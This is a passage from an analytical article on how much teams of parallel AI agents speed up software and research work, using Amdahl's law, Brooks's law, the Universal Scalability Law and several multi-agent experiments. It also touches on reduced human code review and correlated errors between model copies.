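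So the firm's gain depends on whether a change counts as finished when someone merges it or when a colleague has read it closely enough to comment. Compulsory careful human review would have held output far below what the firm reported. The firm avoided that limit by changing what it required rather than by speeding up review. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

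Evidence from outside the firm is mixed on speed but mostly suggests that people review code less closely. At the firm, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than those from humans, and suggests that the agents' pull requests may be narrower in scope. A fast merge may also mean that nobody reviewed the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it examined, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), all of which develop AI or run AI projects, human reviewers by June 2026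 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on all code in early 2024. Comments on code without traceable AI use also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 level, so reviewers treating AI-assisted code differently does not explain the whole decline.

### Tokens and experiments at OpenAI

A research laboratory's results are harder to count than a software firm's releases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices. Agents across the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also at its highest since tracking began in January 2025.

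Ramez Naam reads these data as a 124-fold increase in tokens per researcher and a 1.6-fold increase in experiments. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, that implies an exponent of about 0.1, near the bottom of the range he considers for swarms. But the post's text states neither number, and the first is sensitive to a small starting value. Willison describes the post's chart of the median researcher's daily spending as staying near zero through February and reaching roughly $600 by late August. A 124-fold increase to $600 would require a starting level of just under $5 a day. If the starting level was $10, the increase would be 60-fold. The chart also shows spending in dollars, which rises faster than token use when people switch to a more expensive model.

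The smaller number has problems too. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the extra experiments. More chips for experiments might also have helped more than more tokens for coding. And a researcher who uses agents to choose experiments better might learn more from fewer experiments. Even if Naam's ratio is right, it shows only that token use grew far faster than the number of experiments. Estimating a serial fraction requires knowing how long each step of the research took before and after.

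According to the post, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention over the six months before it appeared. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still decide what to work on and which results to pursue. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

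### Is human judgment the serial step?

Many developers who run agents in parallel agree with Mathews that human judgment is the serial part of the work. He accepts that more gets done with systems like Gas Town, which the programmer Steve Yegge built to coordinate 20 to 30 agents in seven specialised roles. But reading the output of ten more agents can take the rest of the day, even though starting them takes seconds.

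The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks people can hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but humans will keep the steps between tasks, which are essential but hard to formalise. He therefore expects that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would still leave a human bottleneck in the overall process. He cites software as a precedent, since AI now writes almost all the code on many teams. He says these teams work moderately faster, but the benefit to users is still unclear.

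How tight this bottleneck is depends on the human share of the work, which nobody has measured. *AI's most important number has never been measured* makes this point about the professions in general. It starts with medicine, where about three quarters of the work is administration, documentation and coordination, which AI handles well. The post argues that we can't assume the other quarter sets the limit on the speedup, because a record of how people spend their time doesn't show which parts nobody could speed up. A doctor's paperwork may include decisions that only a doctor can make, and some of what looks like judgment may be routine.

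Agents could also review the changes, so that checking speeds up along with writing. The firm that He and colleagues studied has partly done this. It is still unclear whether AI reviewers catch the problems that careful humans would. The firm's coarse measures show no sudden fall in quality, but they would miss slow damage. If the writer and reviewer are copies of one model, they may also miss the same problems.

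In some fields a program can determine whether an answer is correct. A proof assistant checks every line of a proof written in a formal language, so the check doesn't rely on a human reading each line carefully. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but the statement can be much shorter than the proof. Software has partial equivalents in automated tests and in tools that prove a program meets a specification. These can only check requirements that people have written down, and for most products many requirements stay unwritten until someone tries the product and dislikes it.

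The slow step may also have been useful. *TBM 450*, an essay on product development, argues that it is too simple to say the bottleneck has moved. Six rounds of revising a document were tedious, but they gave the team a few days to think again before sending it. When agents turn a customer call into working software within an hour, nobody has time to ask whether the customer meant what they said. If such questions come up after the release, the project has saved less time than its records show.

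### Removing one bottleneck after another

Amdahl's formula gives the maximum speedup for one way of working. When people see which step holds them up, they work on that step next. In the 50-day feature example, suppose agents also make each of the other steps ten times faster, one at a time.

| Steps that are now ten times faster | Days for the feature | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 36.5 | 1.4 |
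| Coding and testing | 27.5 | 1.8 |
| Coding, testing and review | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| All except release approval | 14 | 3.6 |
| All | 5 | 10 |

At the first stage, the measured speedup is 1.4 and the ceiling is 1.43, but that ceiling no longer applies once testing gets faster. Speeding up the tests and speeding up the approval each save nine days, but the first raises the speedup from 1.4 to 1.8 and the second from 3.6 to 10. A process can therefore show little improvement for years and then become much faster when its last slow step is sped up. If the approval stays as slow as it was, improving every other step can deliver the feature at most five times as fast.

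Some evidence suggests that bottlenecks do ease. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the increase in releases grew with each generation of tools, from 10% with autocomplete to 30% once both kinds of agent were added. In their model, autocomplete affects only the writing of code, while agents also take part in later stages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic's research in late 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

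These examples don't show that every bottleneck will disappear. People tend to automate the easiest steps first, so the remaining ones are likely to be harder. Faster coding can also lengthen a later step, as when three times as many changes reach the same reviewers. A forecast in either direction needs to specify which steps will still take time and why. Some steps will stay slow because people want them to. Narayanan regards the human bottleneck as essential for keeping control of AI, and a company might keep its ten-day release approval even once agents could do it in one day.

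## Coordination cost: when more agents make a team slower

In Amdahl's formula, an extra worker may not help, but never slows the work down. Each one shortens the divisible part of the work a little more, so the speedup curve flattens but never falls. The formula leaves out the time that workers take up from each other. In a real team, someone has to divide the work again when a new member joins, members have to tell each other what they have changed, and two of them may make incompatible changes to the same thing. If all this takes more time than the new member's work saves, the team gets slower.

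### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360, the computers that Amdahl had designed. The project ran late although IBM kept adding people to it. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks concluded that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote this rule, now known as Brooks's law, at the start of their paper on teams of agents. Brooks argued that adding people delays the project further because the team has to divide the work again, experienced members have to train the new ones, and everyone has more people to communicate with.

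Whether adding people delays a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose a team of four has 80 worker-days of work left, which will take 20 days. Two new people join. For the first ten days they produce nothing, and two colleagues each spend half their time training them. The team completes 30 worker-days of work in those ten days, and all six people then finish the other 50 in 8.3 days, so the project takes 18.3 days instead of 20. If only 40 worker-days had been left when they joined, the project would have taken 11.7 days instead of 10.

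Training should be a smaller problem for agents than for people. An agent can read a project's files in minutes, and a copy can start with all the text the original has read. The other two problems remain, and communication takes more work as the team grows. A team of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible channel of communication. Five workers have 10 channels, 50 have 1,225, and 10,000 have almost 50 million. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of channels.

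*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* notes that this count is an upper limit, because many pairs may never need to exchange a message. For example, two agents that write unrelated functions have little to settle. How fast communication overhead grows depends on how many of the parts affect each other and which agents have to talk to each other.

### The Universal Scalability Law

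Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed a formula that adds the cost of pairs to Amdahl's Law. He called it the Universal Scalability Law:

S(N) = N/(1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Without the two terms after the 1, N workers would be N times as fast as one. The first term, σ(N − 1), stands for contention, the time workers spend queuing for something that only one of them can use at a time. For agents, this could be a shared file, a test machine or the orchestrator. If κ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with σ as the serial fraction.

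The second term, κN(N − 1), represents the time agents spend keeping their information consistent. If one agent renames a function, every agent that uses it has to learn the new name. N(N − 1) is twice the number of pairs because both agents in a pair spend time on the exchange. The term is tiny for a small team, but it grows with the square of N and eventually exceeds all the other terms.

The formula is easier to interpret as a time. Take a task that needs 100 hours from one worker, with σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.002. Dividing 100 hours by S(N) gives:

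Hours = 95/N + 5 + 0.2(N − 1)

Suppose a job involves 100 hours of work, only 95 of which can be divided among a team. Each worker must also spend 12 minutes coordinating with every other member.

| Workers | Speedup with κ = 0 (Amdahl) | Speedup with κ = 0.002 | Hours needed with κ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| 22 | 10.7 | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
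| 100 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 204.9 |

The team is fastest with 22 workers, at 7.4 times the speed of one. A 23rd member would save the others 11 minutes of work but add 12 minutes of coordination. A hundred workers are 3.9 times as fast as one, slightly slower than five workers, and a thousand take twice as long as one. Most of the gain comes well before the peak, since going from 10 workers to 22 saves less than three hours.

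At five workers, the two speedup columns differ by only about 3%, so an experiment with small teams would need very precise timing to tell whether a curve will flatten or fall. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing Gunther's law on agents in future work, but they compare their results only with Amdahl's.

The speedup is highest when N is about √((1 − σ)/κ). Because of the square root, coordination between each pair of workers has to take a quarter of the time for the best team size to double. Lowering κ from 0.002 to 0.0005 moves the peak from 22 workers to 44 and raises the highest speedup from 7.4 to 10.7. For the best team size to be 10,000, each worker could spend only about three thousandths of a second on each of the others over the whole 100-hour task. No language model can read and answer a message that quickly. A swarm of that size can therefore gain from its last few thousand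 members only if most members don't coordinate directly with each other.

One alternative is to send all communication through an orchestrator, which reduces the number of channels for 100 agents from 4,950 to 100. If each exchange still takes 12 minutes of both sides' time, the total falls from 1,980 agent-hours to 40, which saves a lot of tokens. But an orchestrator that handles one agent at a time needs 20 hours for all 100, so the task takes about as long as before.

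A hierarchy is faster. If ten coordinators each look after ten agents and report to one at the top, each of them needs two hours for its ten exchanges, so the two levels together take four hours. The same scheme would take eight hours for 10,000 agents. But every coordinator has to summarise what it has learned before passing it on, and something important may get lost. Even without a hierarchy, agents learn about each other's work only through messages, whereas a single agent can look back at all of its own work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* calls this loss part of a "coordination tax".

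### Five agents and twenty programming jobs

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how well these ideas from computing apply to language models. They used three programming tasks: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each task consisted of 20 jobs, each to write one short function in its own file, with a full description and a set of tests. They ran teams of one to five agents, with the same model for every agent in a team (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and repeated each combination five times.

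They also varied how the jobs depended on each other. In the highly parallel version, two jobs formed a chain and the other 18 were independent. The chain had ten jobs in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version. The table shows the highest possible speedups for five agents if all jobs take equally long. The paper compares its results with Amdahl's formula, which doesn't account for jobs done at the same time as the chain, so the actual limit is higher than the formula's, by about 40% in the highly parallel version.

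| Version | Jobs in the chain | Speedup of five agents by Amdahl's formula | Actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, a program assigned the jobs before the agents started and gave the whole chain to one agent. As expected, teams gained most on the parallel tasks, less on the mixed ones and almost nothing on the serial ones. Even on the parallel tasks, speedups were significantly below the limit given by Amdahl's formula. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedups, analyzed separately, were not significantly below the limit.

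In the second experiment, the agents chose their own jobs and negotiated by message. That change lowered the median speedup from 1.36 to 0.88 and raised the median number of failed tests during the work from 4 to 19. Both differences appeared with all three models.

The researchers found three kinds of conflict. Two agents sometimes edited the same file at the same time, and one destroyed the other's work. Sometimes an agent rewrote a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round. Other times, an agent tried to write a function before anyone had written the functions it depended on. In one run, three agents running on Gemini all claimed the first job, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

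Agents also spent whole rounds talking without finishing a job. In a Gemini run on a mixed task, 45% of the replies contributed nothing. One waiting agent told its teammates that it would "stand by and cheer them on". In a run with Claude, an agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, saying it was still blocked. Messages and token use increased with team size, but speedup in the self-organising teams showed no clear trend. If the losses had come only from coordination between pairs of agents, each new member should have made them worse. Much of the loss probably came from the step from one agent to two, when agents first had to share files and agree on who did what.

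Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) similarly reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

In both experiments, agents had to wait for slower teammates, but they waited less when they chose their own jobs. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured this delay as the gap between the slowest agent's time in a round and the average. The median gap was 2.64 seconds with assigned jobs and 1.42 seconds with self-chosen ones, because a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't started. This saving was much too small to make up for the conflicts. Among the teams with assigned jobs, the gap was longer on mixed tasks (3.91 seconds) than on parallel ones (1.73 seconds). Large computing systems reduce similar delays by giving a slow machine's job to a second machine and taking whichever result comes first.

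Token use was highest where adding agents could help least. On highly serial tasks with assigned jobs, it rose 5.83-fold. The speedup on these tasks was 1.13, not far below the limit of 1.25, so coordination hadn't slowed the teams much. Token use rose because the experiment required every agent to reply in every round, so agents with nothing to do kept writing and rereading messages.

Some features of the study's design make teamwork look worse than it might be elsewhere. A model writes a short function so quickly that even a brief exchange of messages takes a long time by comparison. In Gunther's formula, κ is the time spent on each teammate as a share of the whole task, so the same exchange would make κ far smaller in a job that takes a day. The agents also had no special training in working together, unlike some newer models.

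Other features make teamwork look better. The researchers specified all the dependencies in advance and gave each function its own file, whereas developers on a real project often discover halfway through that two parts affect each other. The researchers also restarted runs that hit the round limit, up to twice, and excluded those that still didn't finish. All 91 retries were in the experiment where agents chose their own jobs, so the figure of 0.88 leaves out some of the worst runs. The system also relied on the agents' own reports that a job was complete.

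### Dividing a fixed budget

A team might take longer than one agent but produce better work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares how many tasks single agents and teams complete on the same budget, which averages about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Each team member therefore gets fewer steps than an agent working alone. The latest version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

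The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all members exchange messages over several rounds and try to agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message each other.

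| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
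| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81% means the success rate on Finance Agent rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web searches, gaining 9%, and on office tasks, gaining 6%. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

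Individual runs help explain the two extremes. In a financial task about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and never got far with either. In a team, one agent covered regulation and news, another the filings and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, the task is to make an object in the video game Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. An orchestrator split the same task among three agents. One studied the recipe and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did anything necessary.

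The researchers conclude that whether a team helps depends on whether the parts of the task can be done separately. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the results, since Finance Agent and PlanCraft score 0.41 and 0.42 on the study's complexity scale from 0 to 1, yet teams gained most on Finance Agent and lost most on PlanCraft. In PlanCraft, each move changes which moves are possible next, so agents have to keep explaining the current situation to each other. Because the token budget is fixed, those messages leave fewer tokens for planning.

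These results show how best to divide a small budget of 4,800 tokens. With a much larger budget, the agents might still have enough tokens left for planning after sending all their messages. But the extra tokens wouldn't make the task more divisible, and a single agent could use them too.

### Claims that the later version weakened

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Writers on agent teams often quote its most striking numbers, but some of them mean less than they seem to.

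Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent's success rate was above a threshold of 45%. Such a threshold is plausible, because a team has less room to improve on an agent that already does well. The later version keeps the threshold, but its estimate of the underlying effect falls from −0.408 to −0.236 in standardised units. The effect is not statistically significant after a correction for testing many effects at once. It also fails a check that accounts for all the results coming from only six benchmarks.

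The researchers nevertheless describe saturation as their most robust finding. The estimate that best passes their checks is for the single agent's success rate. It is positive, which mainly shows that teams do well on tasks where one agent does well. The saturation claim depends on the interaction between this success rate and the number of agents, and the estimate for that interaction is weaker.

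Evidence from separate benchmarks is mixed. The researchers report that the threshold matched 94% of model-benchmark combinations on the two benchmarks they added later, which would be 15 out of 16. But they tested only 20 tasks per configuration, so a typical success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. On average, WorkBench is well above the threshold, but decentralised teams still gained 6% on it. Terminal-Bench is below the threshold on average, but teams with an orchestrator lost 19%.

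The first version also stated that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4-fold. The later version explains that 17.2 measures extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the records of each run, and reports that teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, while independent teams failed on 63%, or 1.18 times as many. Once the statistical model accounts for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer has a significant effect on success.

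The study's predictive model also became less accurate. In the first version, it explained 51% of the variation in results held back for testing. With six benchmarks, it explains 37%, or 41% with a better measure of each AI model's ability. The first version also reported a fit of 89% for results in a field that wasn't used to fit the model, but the later version acknowledges that success rates in new fields are difficult to predict. The researchers still report that the model picks the best type of team in 87% of held-back cases, but only within the fields used to fit it.

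The contrast between finance and planning is firmer because it doesn't depend on the statistical model. Teams with an orchestrator did 81% better on finance and 50% worse on planning.

### Where team performance peaks

The same study included a smaller experiment with two Google models and teams of up to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked earlier, and teams with an orchestrator gained little beyond five agents. The researchers also estimate that the total number of steps grows with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, which would mean 157 steps for ten agents compared with 7 for one. That estimate is a weak basis for predictions about ten agents, and a weaker one for thousands, because it comes from averages for different types of team with at most four agents and so mixes the effects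 of team size and structure.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* examines a team that can't save time because its agents take turns. One to eight agents discuss a question for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then writes the answer. Two agents make six contributions, and reading all the earlier ones at each turn adds up to 15 readings. Eight agents make 24 contributions, which takes 276 readings. Four times as many agents therefore do about 18 times as much reading, so token use grows roughly with the square of team size.

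Longer discussions also give each agent more text to process, and models can do worse on long texts even when they work alone. To separate these effects, the researchers added meaningless filler so that the text was equally long for every team size. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. The researchers conclude that coordination caused the decline.

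This is good evidence that text length isn't the only cause, but the peak itself is uncertain. The researchers asked 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times, for a total of 51 answers. The fall from 72.5% to 64.7% is a difference of four answers. The decline of 27.45% for Llama-3.1-70B, or 14 answers, is harder to attribute to chance. Teams using smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, didn't clearly benefit at any team size, so group discussion doesn't make up for a weak model.

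*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building eight web applications. It puts the best team size at about eight agents because tokens per agent were lowest there. Beyond that size, total token use grew proportionally faster than the number of agents. A larger team can use fewer tokens per agent and still cost more. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens for a task and eight agents use 40,000 between them, tokens per agent fall by half while the bill quadruples. In the experiment, total token use rose with every increase in team size, so one agent was always cheapest. The team-size results don't include the time taken or the quality of the applications, so they don't show that eight agents were faster or better than four.

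The peaks in these experiments and the 16 agents that NTT Research reported don't reflect a common limit, because some are peaks in accuracy, one is a low point in tokens per agent, and the models, tasks and communication rules differ. None of the experiments shows where a team with a better structure or a more divisible task would peak.

### An orchestrator or a group of equals

Mieczkowski's results seem to favour central control, since teams worked faster and had fewer failures when jobs were assigned to agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, decentralised teams did slightly better on average, completing 47.7% of tasks compared with 46.3% for teams with an orchestrator. But central control means different things in the two studies. In Mieczkowski's first experiment, a program rather than an agent divided the task, using a complete list of the jobs and their dependencies.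 That shows how valuable a correct division is, but an orchestrator that has to work out the division itself needs time and tokens and may get it wrong, as happened with the stone wall.

The decentralised teams in the two studies also worked differently. Mieczkowski's agents wrote parts of one program in a shared set of files, where they could damage each other's work. Those in the other study debated answers, so a disagreement could expose a mistake. For a large program, it is probably safest to divide the work first and then give each agent its own files. For a web search, when nobody knows where the answer is, agents may gain more from sharing what they find.

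An orchestrator can also check results. In the budget study, single agents overlooked something established earlier in 16 to 25% of runs, while teams with an orchestrator did so in 8%. Checking misses some mistakes, particularly if the orchestrator and the agents run on the same model and tend to make the same errors. More communication doesn't always help. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, affected 1.8% of runs with an orchestrator, 3.2% of decentralised runs and 12.4% of hybrid ones. Hybrid teams took 44 steps on average, compared with 28 for those with only an orchestrator, and completed slightly fewer tasks.

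In his book, Brooks described a proposal by Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, to organise programmers on large projects like a surgical team, in which one person makes the main decisions and specialists support them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* adapts this structure for agents, with a coordinator that hands out work and specialists that message each other directly only when their parts depend on each other. On five web applications, these teams completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier system that gives agents the roles of a software company. But they used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so the structure may not explain the whole difference.

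The comparison with Claude Code, the paper's single-agent baseline, comes closer to showing what a team adds. The surgical team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, with about the same number of tokens. With only five applications, that difference could easily be chance. The team took 214.5 seconds on average and Claude Code 159.7, although most of that gap comes from one inventory application on which the team took more than twice as long as Claude Code. The researchers argue that their design will scale because the number of channels grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square, but they did not test larger teams. They also caution that fewer channels don't guarantee lower costs.

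## Independent attempts and duplicated work

Suppose k agents each try the whole problem separately and the team keeps the best result. The agents never communicate, so they can't overwrite each other's files or spend whole rounds talking. Nobody has to divide the work either, so the team needs only the tokens for the attempts and whatever it takes to pick the best one.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

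Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. Each additional hundred attempts helps less, with the second hundred adding 23 percentage points and the third less than nine.

The formula applies to one problem with one value of p, and can mislead when applied to an average over many problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82% and 250 practically all of them. The faults evidently ranged from easy for the model to nearly impossible.

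On an unsolved problem, nobody knows p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p is one in a million, 10,000 independent attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a solution. If the model can't solve the problem at all, p is zero and any number of copies will fail.

### Racing

Suppose a team of agents stops as soon as one attempt succeeds, and each attempt takes ten hours and has a 1% chance of success. One agent working alone would need 100 attempts on average, or 1,000 hours. More agents can make more attempts in each ten-hour round.

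| Agents | Chance of success per round | Average hours needed | Speedup | Average agent-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 105 | 9.6 | 1,046 |
| 100 | 63% | 15.8 | 63 | 1,577 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

Ten agents are almost ten times as fast as one, even though the steps of each attempt must run in order. A lone agent spends most of its 1,000 hours on failed attempts, which don't depend on each other, so different agents can make them at the same time. This is consistent with Amdahl's Law, which only implies that more agents can't shorten a single attempt. The critical path of the whole search is one successful ten-hour attempt. That is 1% of the average time one agent needs, so the speedup can't exceed 100.

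A race can also exploit differences in how long attempts take. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) analyses programs that search at random until they find a solution. In the ideal case, a program is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already run, and the first of N copies to finish takes 1/N as long, on average, as a single copy. If no run can finish before time t, but the same holds afterwards, and a single copy takes m on average, then the first of N copies takes t + (m − t)/N on average. Dividing m by this gives Amdahl's formula, with t/m as the serial fraction.

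They tested this on three puzzles with up to 256 processor cores. In one, the program has to order 700 numbers so that the gaps between neighbours are all different. The shortest of 720 runs took 1,217 steps and the average run took 110,393, so t/m is 1.1% and the ceiling on speedup is 91. The formula predicted a speedup of 67 on 256 cores, and the measured speedup was 48. On another puzzle, where the shortest run was negligible compared with the average, 256 cores were 275 times as fast as one. The excess over 256 is probably due to chance, because the result is an average of only 50 runs whose times varied widely.

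Local search programs of this kind don't always achieve linear speedup. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) points out that proofs of linear speedup cover only the ideal case, and that other distributions of solving times limit how large the speedup can get.

Agents gain less from racing than these programs did, at least on everyday research questions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, raced copies of Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs four specialised helpers. The questions required several steps of web searching, reading files or running programs. Three teams answered 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. The system took the first answer any team returned,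 right or wrong, but the number of correct answers stayed about the same.

These results fit Truchet's formula fairly well. A speedup of 1.7 with three teams implies the shortest possible run takes about 38% of the average time. The formula then gives a speedup of 2.0 for five teams, in the middle of the measured range, and at most 2.6, however many teams run. This is a rough calculation from two team sizes, but it suggests racing a hundred teams on such questions would mostly waste tokens.

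### When attempts repeat each other

Copies of one model have learned from the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all copies do exactly the same thing, and 500 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Statisticians measure the overlap with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if one agent's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if all agents err together. Suppose N agents each estimate a number. Every estimate has an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size, which is the number of fully independent agents who would do as well as the actual team:

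Effective team size = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6 independent agents and a hundred count as 4.8. The ceiling is 1/ρ, so no number of agents can count as more than 5. The formula is Amdahl's with ρ in place of the serial fraction, but here the limit comes from agents repeating each other's work rather than waiting for each other.

Correlations between copies of a model are usually much higher than 0.2. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran teams of up to 30 agents on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. On questions with a right or wrong answer, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 copies were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.53 independent agents. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where 32 answers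 were worth 1.67 independent votes, already 98% of the ceiling of 1.71.

Fortuna and Bertalanič explain that agents' answers correlate even when they are sampled separately, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half. Its average is 50%, and the correlation between two copies' results on the same question is the variance of the model's chances across questions (0.16) divided by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.64. If one copy is right, the question was probably easy, so the next copy will probably be right too.

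### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope, in which each person contributed less as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss in teams of agents. They let the correlation itself change with team size:

ρ(N) = c × N^(−g)

The first parameter, c, sets the level of the correlation. The second, the growth exponent g, sets how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. If g is 0, the correlation stays the same and the effective team size can't exceed 1/c. If g is between 0 and 1, the effective team size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. At g = 0.25, for example, doubling a large team's effective size takes about 16 times as many agents. If g is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of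 agents.

The main experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral) and teams of up to 30 agents. The tasks were difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). After answering on their own, the agents revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, they saw each other's answers. Each agent saw only its own previous answer in one control condition and answers to unrelated questions in another.

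Debating teams reached a ceiling on all three tasks. Teams of different models also reached one, but it was higher.

| Task | c for one model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Ceiling | c for a mix of three models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The abstract claims that mixed teams escape the ceiling, but their growth exponent is still about 0, so adding agents wouldn't raise their effective size past 1.8 to 2.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had lower ceilings than the smaller one. Showing agents answers to unrelated questions instead of letting them debate raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.5 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.2 to 1.9 on GPQA Diamond. Changing how agents communicated removed the ceiling only on the word problems, where the growth exponent without debate was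 about 0.25 and 30 agents reached an effective size of about 6.

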